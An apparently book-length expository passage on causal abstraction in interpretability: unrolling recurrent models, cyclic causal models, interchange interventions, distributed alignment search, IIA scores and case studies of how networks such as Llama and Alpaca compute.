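The equality circuit uses each gate once, so no variable in it depends on itself. But computers and brains reuse their parts. A processor sends different numbers through the same adder many times a second, and a neuron's activity now can affect its activity a moment later. Most definitions of implementation, including the one from Geiger and colleagues, still assume models without loops.

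### One copy for each step

A parity counter is a simple device with this problem. It reads a series of 0s and 1s and stores one bit, S, which is 1 if it has read an odd number of 1s so far. At each step it replaces S with the exclusive OR (XOR) of S and the new input X, which is 1 if the two differ. If we write this as S = S XOR X, S becomes its own parent, and when X is 1 the equation requires S to differ from itself.

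The usual solution is to unroll the model, which means giving each variable one copy per time step:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} \;\mathrm{XOR}\; X_t$$

If S0 is 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 1, then S1 is 0 XOR 1 = 1, S2 is 1 XOR 0 = 1, and S3 is 1 XOR 1 = 0. The model no longer has a loop, because each copy of S depends only on the previous copy and the new input. Geiger and colleagues model Turing machines the same way, with a separate variable for each tape cell at each time step. A complete model would also need variables for the machine's internal state and its position on the tape at each step.

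We have to unroll the model of the hardware too. The counter may keep S in the same memory cell throughout, but constructive abstraction requires a separate group of low-level variables for each high-level variable. If the cell were a single variable, S1, S2 and S3 would have to share it, so we represent the cell with a separate variable for each moment.

### Setting a value once or holding it

In the unrolled model, we can set S1 to 0 and let the counter continue, or we can hold S at 0 for the whole run by setting all three copies of it to 0. Jonas and Kording made the second kind of intervention when they removed a transistor from their simulated processor.

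We can see what each one tests by comparing the counter with a device that records every input and computes the parity from the full record at each step. The table gives S1, S2 and S3 for the inputs 1, 0, 1.

| Change | Counter | Device that starts from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| set S1 to 0 once | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| hold S at 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Only the one-time intervention distinguishes the two devices, because it tests whether later steps use the stored bit. Holding S at 0 overrides the values of S that we would need to observe, but it is more useful for testing claims about what S controls. For example, if S is supposed to switch a lamp, the lamp should stay off for as long as we hold S at 0, whatever the inputs are.

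### When the machine takes more steps than the algorithm

Suppose a processor needs four clock ticks for each step of the parity algorithm. It copies the stored bit from memory into a register, reads the input, combines the two, and writes the result back to memory. The memory cell then contains S1 after tick 4, S2 after tick 8 and S3 after tick 12.

The simplest map uses the cell at those three ticks and puts everything in between in the leftover group. We could instead merge the ticks, matching S1 with the cell from tick 4 to tick 7, during which its content doesn't change. The merged map would leave mixed values untranslated, such as a cell that contains 1 at tick 4 and 0 at tick 6.

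Timing matters with either map. If we change the cell just after tick 4, the processor copies the new value into the register at tick 5, and the rest of the run changes as the algorithm requires. If we wait until tick 6, the change has no effect on later steps, because the register already contains the old value and the processor overwrites the cell at tick 8. We can still read S1 from the cell at tick 6, but S2 no longer depends on it.

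The case is harder when the number of ticks depends on the input. An input of 0 leaves S unchanged, so a designer might save time by having the processor spend only one tick on it. With inputs 1, 0 and 1, S2 is ready at tick 5. With inputs 1, 1 and 1, the cell still contains S1 at tick 5, and S2 isn't ready until tick 8. The cell at tick 5 would have to belong to S2 in the first run and to S1 in the second, but constructive abstraction assigns each low-level variable to one group for all runs.

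We could get around this by first redescribing the machine in terms of events, with one variable for the cell's content after the first input, another for its content after the second, and so on. This redescription is a translation as long as it also records when each event happened. It seems much less suspicious than the translation that turned a lookup table into an equality circuit, because it changes only how we index the steps.

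The algorithm itself may also take more steps on some inputs than on others. If there is a longest run, we can include enough copies for it and let shorter runs repeat their final values. Otherwise, the model needs infinitely many copies.

### Equations with loops

We can keep a loop instead of unrolling it, and treat the mechanisms as equations that must all hold at once. A model without loops has exactly one solution, but Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016) show in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* that a model with loops may have several or none. In the table below, b always copies a. The last two rows are their examples with a specific number filled in.

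| Equation for a | Values of a that satisfy both equations |
|---|---|
| a = b/2 + 9 | 18 |
| a = b − b² + 9 | 3 and −3 |
| a = b + 9 | none |

An intervention can also remove a solution. Another of their examples, without the random noise, has the equations x1 = x2, x2 = x1 + x3 and x3 = −x1. The only solution is 0 for all three. If we set x3 to 1, x1 must equal x2 while x2 must be one greater than x1, which is impossible. Setting x2 to 1 as well restores a solution, with x1 = 1.

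An exact transformation compares the states that two models end up in after an intervention. If a model then has no solution or several, there is no single state to compare, which is awkward for a theory of implementation. The parity counter has this problem if we don't unroll it, since S = S XOR X has two solutions when X is 0 and none when X is 1. We could translate only the interventions that leave exactly one solution, but for the counter those are just the ones that fix S.

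### Bubble sort

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues work through bubble sort, which needs infinitely many variables, and then simplify it into a model with loops. Bubble sort puts a list in increasing order. It compares the first two items and swaps them if the left one is larger, then does the same with the second and third, and so on to the end. It repeats these passes until a pass changes nothing.

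Row 1 of the model contains the input list, and each later row contains the list after one more pass. There are infinitely many rows because longer lists can need more passes. Each row also has infinitely many places, and the unused ones contain a blank symbol. Two other kinds of variables describe each pass. Y is the item the pass is carrying along the list, and Z records whether that item is larger than the next one. The smaller of the two goes into the next row, and the pass carries the larger one on. At the end of the list, the carried item takes the last place.

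On the list 3, 1, 2, the first pass carries the 3. It puts the 1 in first place, then the 2 in second, then the 3 in last. The paper's formulas mistakenly give Y and the next row the same rule and lose the last item. The description above corrects both errors.

| Row | Starting from 3, 1, 2 | Starting from 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
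| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

The output is the list in the first two neighbouring rows that match. These are rows 2 and 3 for the first list and rows 3 and 4 for the second.

Geiger and colleagues simplify this model in stages. They begin by dropping Y and Z, so that each row depends directly on the one before. With another slip corrected, the item in place i of the next row is

$$X_i^{\,j+1} = \min\big(X_{i+1}^{\,j},\ \max(X_1^{\,j}, \dots, X_i^{\,j})\big)$$

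except in the last place, which gets the largest item in the list. The model still follows bubble sort pass by pass, but it no longer includes the separate comparisons within a pass.

They then merge all the rows from row 2 onwards, so that each place in the list has a single variable whose value is its whole history. If the list starts as 3, 2, 1, the history of the first place is 2, 1, 1, 1 and so on, and the history of the second is 1, 2, 2, 2 and so on. These variables form loops, because the histories of the first and second places depend on each other. Each input still has only one solution, since we can work out the histories row by row.

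Finally, they replace each history with the value it settles on, so the mechanisms take an unsorted list to a sorted one. The solution must still depend on the input. If we required only that another pass change nothing, every sorted list would be a solution, including 4, 5, 6.

The model with histories still describes bubble sort. Selection sort swaps the smallest item into first place, then the next smallest into second place, and so on. Starting from 3, 2, 1, it reaches 1, 2, 3 after one pass, so the first place has a different history than in bubble sort. The model with only final values is the same for both algorithms.

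A sustained intervention makes the loss clearer. Suppose we start from 3, 2, 1 and hold the first place at 7 from row 2 onwards. Bubble sort then produces 7, 1, 3, then 7, 3, 7, then 7, 7, 7, because each pass carries another 7 along the list. Selection sort ends with 7, 2, 3. A model whose mechanisms depend only on the input also predicts 7, 2, 3, so it is an abstraction of bubble sort only if we exclude this intervention. This final model therefore describes sorting in general, and we need one of the earlier models to claim that a machine uses bubble sort.

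### Continuous change

Physical systems change continuously, but many of them eventually settle, as bubble sort does. In *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013) build causal models of these systems from differential equations, which give each quantity's rate of change. Once a system has settled, every rate is 0. Setting the rates to 0 gives one equation for each quantity, and solving that equation for the quantity gives its mechanism. Interventions in these models are always sustained, because they hold a quantity fixed from the start and never release it.

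One of their examples is a row of weights joined by springs. Suppose two weights sit between walls 3 metres apart, with three identical springs connecting everything in a line. If Q1 and Q2 are the weights' distances from the left wall, friction eventually brings them to rest where

$$Q_1 = \frac{Q_2}{2}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{Q_1 + 3}{2}$$

The solution puts the first weight at 1 metre and the second at 2 metres. If we hold the first at 0.6 metres, the second settles at 1.8 metres. These equations form a loop, and they correctly predict where each weight settles if we hold the other.

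The causal model contains neither the masses nor the friction, so a heavy, slow system and a light, quick one can have the same model. It also omits the order of events and how long the system takes to settle, which may be what we need to know to answer a question about computation.

The method also requires the system to settle in the same state wherever it starts. Some systems never settle, such as a standard model of predators and prey in which the numbers of wolves and rabbits keep rising and falling. *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (Rubenstein, Bongers and colleagues, 2016) handles lasting oscillations by using a quantity's whole path through time as its value, much like the histories in bubble sort. The system must still approach the same path from any starting point. A computer's memory can't meet that requirement, because a memory cell has two stable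 states and stores a bit by staying in the one it was last put in. Rubenstein and colleagues mention newer work that lets the final state depend on the starting state, which a model of memory needs.

Even when a system reaches equilibrium, its causal model can depend on whether we hold a quantity fixed or let it change. Weinberger's *Intervening and Letting Go* uses the example of a gas under a movable piston. The weight on the piston fixes the gas's final pressure, so heating the gas increases its volume. If we lock the piston instead, heating the gas increases its pressure. In the model of the movable piston, volume has no effect on pressure. But if we halve the volume and hold it there at the same temperature, the pressure doubles, so the model is wrong about this intervention.

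Dash, who studied such cases in 2003, concluded that equilibrium models of this kind are inadequate. Weinberger replies that each model is correct for its own situation, one with the piston locked and the other with it free. This seems right, so a claim about a circuit should specify whether the probe stays attached while the circuit settles. We also cannot assume that a system's own feedback acts like a sustained intervention. In *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (2025), Weinberger argues that typical feedback mechanisms in organisms and machines do not keep constant the quantities they regulate.

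### A recurrent network that stores symbols by size

Recurrent neural networks use the same weights at every step to compute a new state from the previous state and the next input. We can therefore unroll them like the parity counter, but we still have to find out how the state stores what the network has read. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* that small networks unexpectedly store sequences in non-linear representations.

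The researchers trained networks with 48 to 1,024 units to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. While repeating the sequence, a network received each symbol it had produced as its next input. The researchers first tested whether the state stored each position in the sequence in separate quantities. They learned a rotation of the state, like the one that separated P and Q in the two mixed neurons, and assigned each rotated quantity to at most one position. They then made interchange interventions on some of the positions, taking the values from another sequence. If the positions were stored separately, the network should have produced the matching mixture of the two sequences. In a second test, they looked for quantities that stored pairs of neighbouring symbols.

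| Units | Repeats the sequence correctly | Intervention by position | Intervention by pair | Intervention by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The first two methods almost always failed on the two smallest networks, even though these networks could do the task. Csordás and colleagues then noticed that the gates controlling how much of each new symbol enters the state closed gradually as the sequence went on, so later symbols entered with smaller magnitude.

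Decimal digits work in a similar way. We can store the sequence 4, 7, 2 as the single number 4.72. To repeat the sequence, we read off the largest part, 4, and subtract it, which leaves 7 as the largest part. To change the 7 to a 5, we add 0.1 × (5 − 7), which gives 4.52. The last column of the table reports interventions of this kind on the networks, with learned patterns of activity in place of the digits and learned scales in place of the powers of ten.

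These interventions also worked on the largest networks, which do have separate quantities for each position, so their success alone doesn't show how a network stores a sequence. The case for the small networks is stronger because the alternatives failed and because decoders could read out the sequence by removing the symbols one at a time, but not by reading the whole 64-unit state without feeding each symbol back in. Small networks trained without this feedback did store positions separately, so the loop through the output seems to affect how the network uses its memory.

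Geiger and colleagues have since cited this result as a reason to allow non-linear translations, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), which contains Sutter and colleagues' proof, shows the danger of allowing all of them. Csordás and colleagues didn't test any large language models, but they suspect that these models might also store information by size, because the models have to fit many features into a limited state.

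### Models that read their own output

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Most language models are transformers, which compute each token through a fixed series of layers without loops. The only loop is through the text, and we unroll it by including a copy of the layers for each position and a variable for each token, plus another input if choosing the token involves a random draw. The text resembles a tape on which the machine can write new symbols but can't change existing ones. The number of steps varies because the model also produces the marker that ends its answer.

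Suppose we ask a language model to write the parity after each digit of 1, 0, 1. The correct results are 1, 1, 0. We change the first result to 0 and let the model continue. If it writes 0, 1, it is using its written result the way the parity counter uses S1. If it writes 1, 0, it is getting the parity from somewhere else, perhaps the original digits or what its layers computed when it first read them.

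## How is an algorithm tested for inside a neural network?

Editing a language model's written answer can test only the intermediate results that the model writes down. The others exist only as unlabelled patterns of activity inside the network. To find them, researchers usually propose an algorithm first, then search the network for parts that play the roles of its variables, an approach that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where".

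### Carrying the one

To add 17 and 25 on paper, most people add 7 and 5, write down the 2 and carry a 1 to the tens. Whether language models add this way is a worked example in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025).

We first write the algorithm as a causal model. For addition, the model has variables for the digits, a variable Carry that is 1 if the units digits add up to 10 or more, and an output. Then we choose a site, the part of the network where we expect to find Carry. In a transformer, each token has a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer updates. We specify a site by choosing a layer and a token, such as the second number in the sum, and often only some features of the list at that point.

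Next we choose a base input, 17 + 25, where Carry is 1, and a source input, 30 + 47, where Carry is 0. If we set Carry to 0 while the algorithm adds 17 and 25, it returns 32. We do the same in the network with an interchange intervention, which replaces the site's values during the base run with its values from the source run. The swap succeeds if the network outputs 32. The correct sums are 42 and 77, so the network can't succeed by adding either pair correctly.

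Poorly chosen pairs of inputs can make the test useless. With 38 + 47 as the source, Carry is 1 in both runs, so the algorithm predicts 42. The network would also output 42 if the site had nothing to do with carrying.

Some pairs of inputs also fail to separate two variables. A model answering a multiple-choice question might first find the right answer's position and then look up its letter. Suppose the right answer is first in the base question and third in the source. If both questions use the letters A to D, swapping in either the source's position or its letter should give C. If the source uses W to Z instead, swapping in the position should still give C, but swapping in the letter should give Y. Mueller and colleagues therefore vary both the positions and the letters. They also leave out inputs that the network gets wrong, since the algorithm describes correct behavior.

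### Scoring the swaps

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. For a variable $X$, a site $\Pi_X$ and a set $D$ of pairs of base inputs $b$ and source inputs $s$,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\big[\mathrm{Out}(\mathcal{L}_{\Pi_X\leftarrow s}(b)) = \mathrm{Out}(\mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow s}(b))\big]$$

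where the bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

A site can score well above 0 even if it has no influence on the output. In the equality circuit, such a site scores 50%, because two random inputs have the same value of B1 half the time, and the algorithm then predicts that the swap will not change the output. A score of 90% could mean that the swap worked on every pair with the same B1 but on only 80% of the pairs where B1 differed, which are the only pairs on which a site with no influence would fail.

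IIA also compares only the outputs. Suppose we add to the equality circuit a variable that compares A1 with A3 but that nothing else uses. Swapping its value should not change the output, so aligning it with any site that doesn't influence the network's output gives an IIA of 100%. A perfect score is therefore a weaker condition than constructive abstraction, which requires every variable to match.

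### Learning where to look

Early studies tried one group of neurons after another. This is slow, and it fails if neurons mix several quantities, as they did with P and Q in the earlier example. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to solve both problems.

DAS learns a rotation of the activations at a site and assigns some of the rotated quantities to each variable. For a single variable, we can write the chosen directions as the $k$ columns of a matrix $R$, all perpendicular and of length 1. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and source inputs, the swap produces

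$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + R\,(R^{\top}h_s - R^{\top}h_b)$$

Here, multiplying a run's activations by $R^{\top}$ gives its values for the $k$ quantities. The swap adds the difference between the source and base values to the base activations along the columns of $R$, and leaves everything perpendicular to those columns unchanged. For P in the two mixed neurons, $R$ is the single column (0.94, −0.34). The value of P is 0 for the base activations (0.34, 0.94) and 1 for the source activations (0.94, −0.34). The new activations are therefore (1.28, 0.60), the same values we found by hand.

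To learn $R$, DAS starts from a random rotation, makes many swaps and computes a loss for each one:

$$\text{loss} = -\log\big(\text{probability that the network gives to the algorithm's predicted output}\big)$$

Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation in small steps that reduce the average loss, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. IIA wouldn't work as the loss because a tiny change in the rotation usually leaves the number of successes unchanged, so gradient descent would have no direction to follow.

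For a layer of 32 neurons, DAS took 502 seconds, whereas Geiger and colleagues estimate that trying every group of 16 would take about 19 years. The researcher still has to choose the layer and $k$.

Because DAS trains the rotation to make swaps succeed, we need to test the rotation on pairs that weren't used in training. Success on new pairs of the same kind can show that DAS hasn't just memorized its training pairs. Pairs with new wordings or numbers are a harder test, since they can show whether the alignment depends on details that the algorithm ignores. Even if the rotation passes both tests, a swap can succeed by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

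### Early results on the equality task

In that first DAS study, the researchers trained small three-layer networks on the equality task, representing each object as a random list of numbers. The networks answered every test question correctly, including those about objects they had never seen. The researchers then used DAS to search the networks for three algorithms that each solve the task perfectly. One computes both B1 and B2, one computes only B1 before the final step, and one keeps only the identity of the first object. The table gives the best IIA for each.

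| Intermediate variables | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Search over groups of neurons, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 and B2 | 100% | 67% | 53% | 60% |
| B1 only | 99% | 65% | 50% | 64% |
| first object | 52% | 55% | 52% | 50% |

The scores are for training pairs, but memorization seems unlikely, because DAS used 640,000 examples to learn a rotation with at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries. The scores drop after layer 1, presumably because the network has already started to combine the two comparisons.

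High scores for B1 could mean that the directions encode whether the two objects match, or that they encode only the objects and later layers compare them. To distinguish these cases, the researchers learned a second rotation inside the directions for B1 and tried to swap the first object alone. The IIA was about 51%, no better than chance, so the network seems to have kept only whether the objects matched.

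The same check gave a different answer for BERT, an older language model, which had been trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a variable for whether one word implies the other, with an IIA of 100%. But swapping a single word inside those directions also worked, with an IIA of up to 98%. The directions held the two words, and later layers could still work out the relation between them. A perfect IIA can therefore show that a site determines a variable's value even when the network has not yet computed that variable.

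### Testing a larger model

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) extended the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Their version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many directions each variable needs. They asked Alpaca to say yes if an item cost between two given amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and no otherwise. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers compared four algorithms and used random rotations to measure how well a meaningless alignment would score.

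| Intermediate variables | Random rotation | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|
| whether the price is above the lower limit | about 50% | 90% |
| the same, and whether it is below the upper limit | about 50% | 86% |
| the midpoint between the limits | about 60% | 70% |
| both limits stored as one interval | about 60% | 72% |

The top two algorithms are compatible. Moving the upper comparison into the final step turns the algorithm with two comparisons into the other. The midpoint algorithm's 70% is only about 10 points above what a random rotation achieves, so it gives that algorithm little support.

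The best evidence comes from testing an alignment on a changed task. Wu and colleagues trained an alignment with limits of $5.49 and $8.49, then used it unchanged with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. The IIA was 94% with the original limits and 95% with the new ones. Alignments also scored 83% both when the researchers added irrelevant text and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". These checks exposed alignments that the method had found by chance in an untrained network.

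### What does an IIA of 90% mean?

An exact transformation either holds or doesn't, so it can't describe a result like Alpaca's. Approximate abstraction measures how closely two models match. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues define it with three choices: a function Sim that compares two states, a probability distribution $P$ over interventions, and a statistic $S$ that summarizes the comparisons in one number:

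$$S_{i\sim P}\big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)),\ \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\big)\big]$$

For IIA, Sim is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is the average. Other choices of Sim and $S$ can give the same pair of models very different scores. In one of their examples, the low-level model adds two whole numbers, while the high-level model rounds both down to a multiple of 10 before adding. For 17 + 25, the true sum rounds down to 40, but the high-level model returns 10 + 20 = 30. It is wrong by 10 whenever the final digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs. If every pair is equally likely, the high-level model is right 55% of the time and has an average error of 4.5. Sander Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Joseph Halpern proposed a stricter definition in 2019 that uses the largest error, which is 10 in this example.

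An IIA of 90% therefore means that nine in ten of the swaps the researchers sampled gave the predicted output, not that the algorithm has a 90% chance of being correct. The failures could be spread evenly or include every case of one important kind. Another algorithm might also score 95%. The first DAS study recommends comparing the scores of several algorithms, which also helps when the network makes mistakes that none of them predicts.

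A low score doesn't prove that the algorithm is absent. Wu and colleagues point out that DAS can miss a variable that a network stores in a highly non-linear way, and that we can only test the algorithms we think of.

### A common benchmark

Different studies used different tasks and scores, so it was hard to tell which methods worked best. Mueller and colleagues built their benchmark to compare methods directly. Researchers submit a site in the network and a way of picking out features there, and a server tests both on examples the researchers haven't seen.

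The table gives some of the initial results for two language models, Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B. The two variables are Carry and the position of the right answer in easy multiple-choice science questions. Each cell gives the average IIA across layers, then the best layer's IIA.

| Features | Position, Llama | Carry, Llama | Carry, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 74%, 84% | 54%, 65% | 31%, 35% |
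| single neurons | 69%, 82% | 47%, 58% | 33%, 43% |
| principal components | 72%, 83% | 37%, 56% | 32%, 44% |
| sparse autoencoder features | 55%, 67% | 38%, 55% | 32%, 44% |

Principal components are the directions in which activations vary most. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to describe activations with a few features at a time, and its training doesn't depend on which algorithm we want to test. Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS works best overall and that sparse autoencoder features are no better than single neurons. However, DAS has the lowest scores for Carry in Gemma.

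The results for Carry are weak evidence for the paper-and-pencil algorithm. Llama answered 96% of the additions correctly, but the best alignment predicted its answers after only 65% of swaps. Llama may add in some other way, or it may store Carry in a form that none of these methods can isolate. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), later entries that used non-linear methods during training did substantially better, but a more flexible method can also find alignments that are less informative about the network.

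### How Llama adds months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used swaps to test which of two algorithms Llama-3.1 8B uses when both would give the same answers. They asked the model questions such as what month is six months after August. It might count around a cycle of twelve and go straight to February, or it might add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. The first algorithm seemed natural because earlier work had found that language models represent months in a circle.

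The researchers first used DAS to find where the calculation happens. Just before the final processing step in layer 18, swapping the starting month worked almost every time. Just after it, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and the IIA for the answer reached 100%. The pattern was similar for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition, even though the researchers trained DAS separately on each.

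They then swapped activations between different kinds of questions. If the model uses ordinary addition, moving its result for 6 + 8 into a question about months should produce February. Swaps from addition gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours, and for months they were about as accurate as the model normally is. In the other direction, moving the result for "six months after August" into an addition question should produce 14. Such swaps gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114, and never made the model answer with a month.

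The clearest evidence against counting around a cycle comes from different sums that lead to the same month. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, so an algorithm that goes straight to the month should make them interchangeable, but they produced different numbers after the swap into addition. When the model gave the wrong month, as it did for twenty months after October, it had still computed the correct sum in 63% of swaps, so its mistake was often in converting the sum to a month.

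Feucht and colleagues also identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in that part of layer 18, that do the addition in all four tasks. Groups of these neurons track the sum in cycles of different lengths, such as 2, 5 and 10. The cycle of length 10 gives the last digit. Such an adder might not need a separate variable for carrying, which could be one reason Carry scored poorly in the same model. The evidence for ordinary addition is strong, but some swaps succeeded only 40% to 60% of the time, so much remains unexplained.

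### Two other tests

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests the same kind of hypothesis with different swaps. It replaces a site's activations only with those from inputs that give the same value to the variable the site is supposed to carry. If two neurons carry B1 and the current input is 1, 1, 0, 1, we can replace their activations with those from any input whose first two values are equal. Connections that are irrelevant under the hypothesis receive activations from random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network's performance shouldn't get worse.

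Causal scrubbing can accept a hypothesis that claims too much because it never changes the value of a variable. Suppose someone claims that in the small equality network, units H1 and H2 carry a copy of all four inputs, H3 and H4 carry another copy, and the network returns 1 only if both copies give the answer 1. The only input with the same four values is the original input, so every replacement leaves the units unchanged and the hypothesis gets a perfect score.

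The earlier interchange intervention on this network refutes the hypothesis. With 1, 1, 0, 1 as the base and 0, 1, 1, 1 as the source for H1 and H2, the network returned the equivalent of 1, but the hypothesis predicts 0, which is the correct answer for both inputs.

Causal scrubbing tests a whole hypothesis at once, while researchers often report IIA for one variable at a time. IIA for B1 can be high even if the hypothesis is wrong about which neurons carry B2. Causal scrubbing would reveal this mistake because it would randomize the activations of the neurons that really carry B2, making the network's answers worse. Testing B2 with interchange interventions would reveal it too.

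A claim that is too detailed can pass both tests. Suppose we claim that H1 and H2 carry the values of A1 and A2, but the network keeps only whether those values match. Swapping the units still gives the output we would expect from swapping both values, and the claim also passes causal scrubbing. But it does not meet the full definition of abstraction, because H1 and H2 are both 0 whether A1 and A2 are both 0 or both 1, so no map can recover the two values.

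Path patching tests connections between parts of a network. We choose a sender and a receiver, then recompute the receiver using the sender's activations from the source input while holding other chosen parts at their base values. Then we run the base input again, changing only the receiver. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents the method as a way to state and test claims about which parts of a network matter for a behavior. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used it to study how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences with the right name.

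In the equality network, suppose H1 and H2 are the sender and the base and source are the same as before. If K2 is the receiver, K2 changes from 1 to 0 and the network's answer changes from 0 to 1. If K1 is the receiver, nothing changes. So for this base and source, the first pair affects the answer through K2 and not through K1.

This doesn't tell us what information travels along the path. The same result would fit the false claim that H1 and H2 send K2 information about which input is larger. To refute that claim, we would need to exchange the values (1, 0) and (0, 1). The exchange reverses the order of the inputs but doesn't affect K2. Path patching can therefore support a wrong algorithm that has the right connections.

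### Finding where a hypothesis fails

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for the inputs on which an imperfect hypothesis works. They first keep only inputs that the network answers correctly and find a candidate alignment. They then test pairs of inputs and connect a pair if swaps between them succeed in both directions. Next they search for a large group of inputs with at least 98% of the possible connections. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group.

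One example is a GPT-2 model trained to compute "(o1 and o2) or o3", where each part is true half the time. DAS found a site that seemed to carry the final answer, with an IIA of about 78%. The method split the inputs by whether o1 and o2 were both true. When they weren't, the answer was o3, and swaps between such inputs worked. Swaps also worked between inputs where o1 and o2 were both true, though this is less impressive because the answer is then always true. Swaps between the two groups often failed.

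The obvious explanation is that the site carries only o3. We can check this with a calculation. If it carries o3 and nothing else, a swap fails only when o3 is false in the source and "o1 and o2" differs between the two inputs:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{3}{4} = \tfrac{3}{16}$$

The expected IIA is therefore about 81%, close to the observed 78%. Li and colleagues added "o1 and o2" to the algorithm as a separate variable, found a good site for it, and repeated this until they had recovered all the steps.

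When we choose inputs because a hypothesis works on them, its success on those inputs is much less surprising. The classifier is an important safeguard because it tests whether the boundary also holds for inputs that weren't used to draw it. It also helps that we can describe this boundary in ordinary terms, because we would learn little from a group that we could describe only as the inputs where the hypothesis works.

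### How many swaps are enough?

Researchers can test only a sample of all possible swaps, and they often look at the results as they go. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field's standards are still developing and that recent papers have called for falsifiable, reproducible claims. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats IIA as an estimate of an average over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions, and calculates the estimate's uncertainty.

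If we decide on $n$ swaps in advance, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the measured score is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true average. With 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, this is about 4.3 percentage points, so a measured IIA of 90% means that the true figure is probably between 86% and 94%. To get within 2 points, we would need about 4,600 swaps.

This guarantee fails if we keep checking the score and stop when it looks good, so Asiaee gives intervals that stay valid however often we check. The simplest version is much wider, about 9.5 points on either side after 1,000 swaps. In Asiaee's experiments, a version that accounts for how much the results vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps to confirm a high score. Researchers can also concentrate on swaps they expect to fail, as long as they give those swaps less weight in the average.

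In Asiaee's tests on image classifiers and GPT-2 small, some apparent differences between methods had too little statistical support. The results also depended on which interventions the researchers sampled. Swapping each variable with a probability of 10% is a much milder test than swapping each with a probability of 50%, and a guarantee for one doesn't apply to the other. Sampling more swaps can make an estimate more precise, but it doesn't help researchers decide which swaps to sample.

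## Which interventions count as evidence?

When we test a system, we can set its internal variables to any values, or only to values that some input produces. This choice can determine whether the system counts as implementing an algorithm.

### A setting that no input produces

The small equality network stops matching the circuit if we set both H1 and H2 to 1 while X3 and X4 are equal. Our map assigns B1 = 1 because H1 and H2 are equal, so the circuit gives C = 1, but the network outputs 0.02, which means C = 0.

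We could fix this case with a different map, on which B1 is 1 only if H1 and H2 add up to 0. It agrees with the first map on every input and correctly assigns B1 = 0 to (1, 1). But no map works for every setting. If X3 and X4 are equal, the network gives C = 0 for both (1, 0) and (200, 0), so both settings must stand for the same value of B1. If X3 and X4 differ, it gives C = 1 for (1, 0) and C = 0 for (200, 0), so they must stand for different values. If every setting counts as evidence, these units don't carry B1, even though the network's weights were chosen by hand to make them do so.

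The argument for counting every setting is that implementation depends on what a system would do in different states. Putnam's rock failed because of states it never entered, and it seems arbitrary to ignore other states just because our inputs don't reach them. We might also use new inputs later. If someone enters 200, 0, 0, 1, the first two units become (200, 0) and the network gives the wrong output, the one for one matching pair and one non-matching pair. Testing (200, 0) in advance would have revealed this problem. No input can produce (1, 1), because H1 is above 0 only if X1 is larger than X2, and H2 only if X2 is larger than X1, so testing that setting wouldn't have revealed a similar problem.

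On the other hand, nobody designed or trained the network to handle settings it never reaches. A calculator adds correctly even though it would fail at 10,000 volts, and almost any device fails under some conditions. Geiger and colleagues leave unreachable settings out of constructive abstraction, although exact transformations in general can include them. They also define recursive interchange interventions, which use the value a variable takes after an earlier swap, so the permitted values can include some that don't occur in ordinary runs.

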